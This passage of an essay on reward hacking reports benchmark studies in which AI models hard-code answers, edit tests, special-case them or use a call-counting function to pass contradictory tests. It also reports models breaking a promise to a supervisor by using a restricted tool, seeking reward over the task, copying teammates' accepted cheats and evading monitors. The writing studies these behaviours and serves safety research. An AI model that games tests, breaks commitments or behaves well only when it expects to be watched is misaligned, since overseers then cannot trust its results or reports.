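Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, but all three agents hard-coded answers far more often when an honest solution was unlikely to pass. The table does not count partial methods, such as solving small inputs properly and printing 0 for all large ones, which Claude Code submitted on 30 of the clear problems. *EvilGenie* classes this as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. Three of these programs passed both the visible and the held-out tests because the test cases covered the possible inputs poorly.

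*ImpossibleBench* makes honest success impossible on every task. Its researchers had a language model alter the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written description. They either changed one expected answer or added a second test that conflicts with the first:

```
assert f(2) == 4
assert f(2) == 5
```

No ordinary function passes both tests, but one that counts its calls does:

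```
calls = 0
def f(x):
    global calls
    calls = calls + 1
    return 3 + calls
```

The first call returns 4 and the second returns 5. Models also edited the tests, wrote special cases for them, or returned an object that compares as equal to everything, much like AlphaEvolve's redefined list. Any pass must involve a shortcut, so the pass rate measures how often models cheat.

On SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and OpenAI's o3 39%. The agents had been told to put the task description ahead of the tests and to stop if a test was flawed. On the contest problems with one changed answer, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time.

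The 76% is how often GPT-5 cheats on tasks with a test like this, not how often it cheats in normal use. If one real task in 20 had such a test, and GPT-5 cheated at the same rate on those and never on the rest, its overall rate would be about 4%.

On the contest problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strictest one, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The loosest prompt asked the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so some of that cheating came from a contradictory request. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt no longer mentioned passing the tests. Even with the strictest prompt, o3 cheated 33% of the time, and on SWE-bench tasks a stricter prompt only reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

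Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped models from editing the tests, but they could still write special cases for them.

The two benchmarks give mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. *ImpossibleBench* found that they generally did on SWE-bench tasks, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. *EvilGenie* found no clear trend over time across all the models, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. The paper warns that the cheating may just have moved to harder tasks, since newer models can solve more of a fixed benchmark honestly. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Højmark and colleagues report that METR more recently tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating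 than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Capability alone doesn't determine how often a model cheats, and the developer's training probably matters a good deal.

### Models that aim at the grader

Counting exploits doesn't show why a model behaves well the rest of the time. It may be disposed to do the task, or it may predict that a grader would catch an exploit. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which is working out what would earn a high reward and then doing it. The table also applies this distinction to evolved programs.

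| | No reasoning about reward | Reasoning about reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits the evaluator | The empty-list program | A model that hard-codes answers because it expects to get away with it |
| Does the task | The formula x² + x + 1 | A model that solves the problem because it expects hard-coding to be caught |

Classic genetic programming produces only the cases in the first column. The model in the bottom right cell passes its tests and gives correct answers, but it might stop if it believed nobody was checking.

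Højmark, Scheurer, Meinke and other researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies misaligned AI, looked for this behaviour directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They changed what a model believed about its grader and observed whether its behaviour changed too. Because a model might suspect a test if the prompt simply stated the grader's preference, they trained the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the preference as fact.

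Suppose the articles say that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python. If the model starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore made two copies of the model. One learned that the grader prefers comprehensions while users prefer ordinary loops, and the other learned the reverse. The grader gap is

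(rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate of comprehensions in the second copy)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed which of the three each model had learned to please.

They then applied the method to several stages of an o3 training run that included no safety training. On average over 14 coding evaluations, the model's choices favored the grader more at later stages, while its preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

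In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
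|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues add that 87% was close to the late model's rate before it read any invented documents, so nearly all of the late model's gap comes from the copy that became honest. That copy became honest because it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

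The figures come from intermediate versions of one model without safety training, so they don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The effect also may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. That was a course project, but it is a reason to doubt Meinke's view that models now become reward-seekers fairly consistently.

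### Why training might spread reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which varied enough training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

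If 1,000 training tasks come from ten environments, a trick that works in only one environment can help on about 100 tasks. If they come from 500 environments, it can help on about two. Reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and doing that, can help on all 1,000. But doing what the user asks is equally general, so the variety of environments alone doesn't explain why training would favor reward-seeking over it.

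Faulty graders could favour reward-seeking over honest work. Suppose both strategies earn an average reward of 0.9 when the grader is sound, but 2% of tasks have a faulty grader that gives 1 to reward-seeking and 0 to honest work. Reward-seeking then averages 0.902 and honest work 0.882. If each strategy's share grows in proportion to its reward, reward-seeking rises from 1% to 47% after 200 rounds. With faulty graders on only 0.2% of tasks, it reaches about 1.6%, and with none it stays at 1%. Real training adjusts one model instead of a population, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism. They suggest that fixing graders during training both removes individual exploits and weakens the pressure towards reward-seeking.

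Fixing the graders can't remove reward-seeking that a model has already learned. If a grader always rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model and an honest one act the same way and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the honest one.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Exploits can also spread without any further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by breaking an explicit rule against cheating. Each team shared a record of its members' submitted code, usually labelled accepted or rejected. The rates below come from several of the experiments.

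| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A record of honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

In the first round, when the record was empty and teams had nothing to copy, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. With that sentence included, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. With it removed, 4 of 68 agents working in teams cheated.

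Cheating carried over to new tasks only under some conditions. Within one conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheater was enough for cheating to reach 30% after three rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem. The model matters too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Many of the experiments, including all the networks, used a single OpenAI model.

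These results apply directly to evolution driven by language models, although Vaid didn't test this. Systems such as OpenEvolve put high-scoring programs into the prompt, which resembles showing an agent a teammate's accepted work. An exploit could therefore spread both through selection, which keeps the program, and through the language model, which copies its method. Labelling the program as an exploit might not be enough, since many agents copied cheats that had been rejected. Removing it from the prompts would be safer.

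### The case for scepticism

A sceptic can reply that researchers usually find and fix exploits, and that the searches still produce real solutions. Good evidence supports the second point, such as AlphaEvolve's machine-checked Kakeya construction. On the clear problems in *EvilGenie*, Codex with GPT-5 produced legitimate correct solutions 77% of the time and hard-coded answers less than 1% of the time.

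It's hard to know whether researchers usually find the exploits, because nobody can count the ones that remain hidden. The people who ran the searches missed exploits in Sakana's kernels and GenProg's 2012 repairs, and outsiders could catch them because the code was public. If a company uses an evolved program or a trained model internally, outsiders may never check it.

Patches have also had mixed results. Krcah, Ofria and Poolside each fixed one exploitable flaw and then found another. But a series of patches can end, as Ofria's did when he stopped relying on a separate test and tracked his organisms in their main environment.

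The equivalent for a language model would be to monitor its real work, which should catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. But Højmark and colleagues count a monitor as another kind of grader, so a reward-seeker might behave well only where it expects the monitor to be working. *ImpossibleBench* found that language-model monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.
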